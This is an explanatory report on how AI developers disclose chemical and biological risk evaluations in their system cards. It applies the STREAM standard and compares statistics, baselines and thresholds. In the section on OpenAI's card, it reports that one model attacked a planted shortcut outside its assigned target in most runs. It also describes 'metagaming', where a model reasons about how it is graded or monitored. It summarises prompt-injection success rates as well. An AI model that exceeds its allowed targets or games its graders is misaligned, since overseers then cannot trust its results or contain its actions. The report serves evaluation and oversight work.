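In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had said too little about their ChemBio evaluations for a useful comparison. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers couldn't have written them to meet it.

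For most evaluations, two of the three researchers graded each criterion independently and recorded their reasons. All three then discussed the grades and settled most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. The researchers sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them. All three helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

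| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported evaluation | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. For example, STREAM has one set of questions for human graders and another for automated ones.

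The developers could have done much better by adopting one another's reporting practices. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in one or more of the three reports, including eight that were fully met. All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

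None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discuss three of these: an example question, a full account of elicitation (how the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance), and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For the third, Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues also wanted to know how results on several tests would combine to raise the model's risk level.

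### How missing information changed the reading

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and the new model did somewhat better on each. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A reviewer who saw only the first chart would know that the model had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

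The researchers note in the chart's caption that Gemini had to choose one correct answer on the virology test, while the experts had taken a harder version that required every correct answer. The chart therefore makes Gemini look better relative to experts than a fair test would. A human baseline helps only if people and models take the same test, or if the chart makes the difference clear.

The same two versions of the virology test gave different pictures of OpenAI's progress.

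| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers (tested later by SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

In OpenAI's report, the newer model seemed no better at virology than the older one. SecureBio, which developed the test, found a 9-point gap between them using a version with a harder answer format. Reed and colleagues suggest that the version OpenAI used may have been too easy to reveal a difference. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the answer format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

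OpenAI had disclosed that it used the easier version, and SecureBio didn't publish its recommended method until after the o3 report. The report was therefore accurate, but a non-specialist reader would have had little reason to suspect that the format mattered. OpenAI handled ProtocolQA better by clearly explaining that it had changed the test from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

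Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time, and they recommended repeating the comparison on newer reports. Anthropic's system card of September 1, 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The card is more than 200 pages long, and its section on chemical and biological risks has several of the features recommended in STREAM.

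In one figure, Anthropic plots each expert's rating as a dot and prints the meaning of every score below the chart. The experts used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated how much it had helped from 0 to 4 and how feasible the scenario was from 0 to 3. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches a score of 3, but a third gave it 0. If the first two did give 3s, the three ratings average 2, a score none of them chose. Because the figure shows individual ratings, a reviewer can see the disagreement and ask about it.

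Another figure shows two long virology tasks, with a dashed line at 0.80, the score Anthropic considers notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. A small error could move the first score below the line, so its margin of error would matter if the decision depended on it. But Anthropic already treats models of this class as able to help with known weapons and applies the corresponding safeguards.

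For the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic shows averages over all trials with 95% bootstrap intervals. It also reports how the scores of two older models changed when it updated the testing software.

| Model | Old software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

The update reversed the ranking of the two older models. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for its safety judgment. It published both sets of figures, so readers can see that a gap of 3 or 4 points between models may come from the software.

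The human experts averaged 0.221 on this test, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable. All three models score more than twice that average, so the comparison with experts still shows how capable the models are, but a reviewer needs a harder test to tell them apart. For a task on designing RNA sequences, which is relevant to novel weapons, the human comparison group has 57 people from the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology.

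The fourth test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by gene synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. A model would have to meet them for all ten to reach Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern". Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some valid designs and accept others that wouldn't work biologically, and it plans to retire the test. Without that warning, a reader might be far more reassured by a score of one in ten than they should be.

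To keep refusals from lowering the scores, Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the usual harmlessness safeguards. STREAM asks developers to disclose such substitutions.

Anthropic refers readers to its earlier system cards for details of the known-weapons tests. This saves space, but STREAM wouldn't give credit for those details, and a reviewer has to search other long documents to find them.

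### OpenAI's report of September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. Its misuse and alignment sections include displays that suit several of this field's questions.

One table shows how often each model refused a fixed set of adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A chart shows the results when an attacker can adapt and try again. OpenAI counts the model as successful for a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This is the "succeeds every time" measure from the section on summary statistics. The chart plots it for a range of budgets so that a reviewer can choose a realistic one.

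Another figure shows the estimated chance that at least one attack hidden in web pages, files or other outside content succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. The estimates are based on 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, the estimated chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also ran its own test of such attacks, but plotted how often the model resisted them. That rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. OpenAI labels the first chart "lower is better" and this one "higher is better".

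OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, show the value of publishing a score before and after an adjustment. Longer answers tend to earn more points on this test, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length and publishes the unadjusted scores too.

| Model | Adjusted for length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 58.7 |
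| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 55.4 |

Astra ranks first with the adjustment and third without it. The adjustment is reasonable, because users gain little from padding, but a reader who saw only the first column would not know how much the ranking depends on it.

Several of OpenAI's alignment results are zeros. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases at its maximum reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test used only two planted services in unusual conditions. A reader who knows the number of independent runs can work out how high the true rate on this test might be, but more runs of the same test wouldn't show whether Astra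 respects boundaries elsewhere.

Six days after publication, OpenAI revised its section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. "To reduce confusion", it removed a plot that compared metrics. It also added excerpts from the model's reasoning to illustrate the difference between thinking about the grader and acting on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. Examples probably explain this difference better than a plot, but they can't show how common each behaviour is, so a reviewer needs both.

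Changelogs can also reveal problems with the data behind a chart. When Anthropic replaced the ARC-AGI-1 chart in its Claude Opus 4.5 card, it corrected its description of the training data. It had originally reported training only on the public training questions, but it had used a reshuffled set that also included public test questions. Readers therefore can't treat the old chart's public-test scores as results on unseen questions.

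### What outside reviewers couldn't check

Outside reviewers can judge only what a developer discloses. The Opus 4 report from spring 2025 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or precise technical instructions. Outsiders can learn very little from a score on such a test, even with a confidence interval.

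Elicitation is hard to check for a similar reason. If a model scores poorly, an outsider needs to know whether the evaluator gave it good tools, enough computing time and several attempts. Reed and colleagues found basic information about elicitation in many reports, but none of the three they graded contained a complete account. They suspect that some developers withhold details that could help attackers or competitors.

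Reviewers also have trouble when the standard for a decision changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on an earlier Anthropic release, Mowshowitz objected to a new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people make such weapons. Under the new definition, it must be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, which is harder to satisfy. Anthropic calls this a revision in its policy but called it a clarification in the system card. Mowshowitz considers it a weakening of the policy.

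Anthropic could reply that the new definition describes the real obstacle more accurately, but Mowshowitz doubts that expertise is the only obstacle that matters. Either way, the change affects how to interpret the ratings in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic reports there that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a "world-leading expert", which is reassuring under the new definition but wouldn't settle the question under the old one. A chart that spans such a change should show both thresholds and the date of the switch.

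Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies' safety practices more broadly. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but put OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with external testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The two reports from September 2026 come from the developers with the best grades overall and for risk assessment, so they probably make reporting across the industry look better than it is.

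### Official requirements and stricter standards

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than STREAM on examples. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report for each of their most advanced models. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and any transcripts that materially affect the developer's understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more.

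Random selection prevents a developer from choosing only flattering examples, but five transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously in 2% of runs, five random transcripts have a 90% chance of containing no dangerous behaviour. They show a regulator what the test is like, but the regulator needs the additional transcripts and the full scores to see the worst results. The requirement applies to the report sent to the AI Office, so the public may see less.

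Many researchers outside AI safety still omit basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only 16% of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a stricter minimum standard for evaluations of AI in software engineering. Researchers would have to report how good the results are, how much they vary between runs, and how precisely they have been estimated. An invented example shows why the variation matters. Two models average 53% and 54% over 100 runs of a test, but their standard deviations are 17.5 and 34.4 points. STREAM calls for a measure of uncertainty, which could be a narrow interval around each mean, but makes reporting the spread of results optional.

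Ortin also recommends adding runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. This saves money on consistent models, but it can miss rare behaviour. Suppose an evaluator stops when a 95% Wilson interval is less than 10 percentage points wide, which takes 35 runs if none is dangerous. A model that behaves dangerously 1% of the time has a 70% chance of showing no dangerous behaviour in 35 independent runs. A safety evaluator should instead continue until the upper end of the interval is below the policy's limit.

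### Releasing the individual results

In the 2023 paper *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued that researchers should release the result for every test item as well as the averages. Readers could then redraw a misleading chart, choose another threshold, or run paired and clustered analyses. The archive of item-level responses, the ImpactBench website and the published Inspect logs mentioned earlier already make some of this possible.

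Dangerous-capability tests are harder to share, but a developer could publish the scores without the questions. Each row of a table could give an item number, a broad topic, the run, the score, and whether the model refused. Two models with 200 items and ten runs of each would need only 4,000 rows. Outsiders could check the statistics and look for topics on which the new model had become worse. They still couldn't tell whether a question was faulty or a judge model had scored an answer incorrectly, so an independent evaluator would need access to the transcripts.

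### Objections to fuller reporting

Publishing test questions can spoil a test, because developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. Reed and colleagues accept this but argue that publishing one example carries much less risk than publishing a whole benchmark, and gives outsiders most of what they need to understand a private test. The developer can also exclude the example from scoring after publishing it.

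Hazardous content is a stronger reason for secrecy. STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts of an example. In its sample text, an imaginary developer hides the pathogen, the genetic changes and over 1,000 words of the answer. Readers see only the structure of the task and a note that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. They can learn what kind of skill the test measures but can't judge whether the answer is correct.

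If a developer can't publish some details even in that form, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The developer then loses no credit for omitting them. This works only if the body has the time and expertise to examine the material, so the statement should specify what the body checked.

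The effort required depends on what the developer has already done. Reporting the number of items, the number of runs and a confidence interval takes a few minutes if the evaluator has kept the results. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that many needed only a few sentences. A new human baseline is much more expensive. In their sample text, 15 experts work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, which comes to up to $24,000 before bonuses and recruitment costs. STREAM doesn't require a baseline if the developer explains why it isn't feasible, and a developer that cites cost can get full credit by giving a rough estimate.

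Length is the hardest objection to answer with more disclosure, since a reviewer with an afternoon can't read 200 pages carefully. STREAM helps a little by letting developers describe shared methods and threat scenarios once, and it comes with a three-page template. Developers could also move individual scores and detailed methods into linked files, as long as each chart keeps the facts a reader needs to interpret it. But under STREAM's current rules, a report would lose credit for moving a required detail to a linked file, even if the link was beside the chart.
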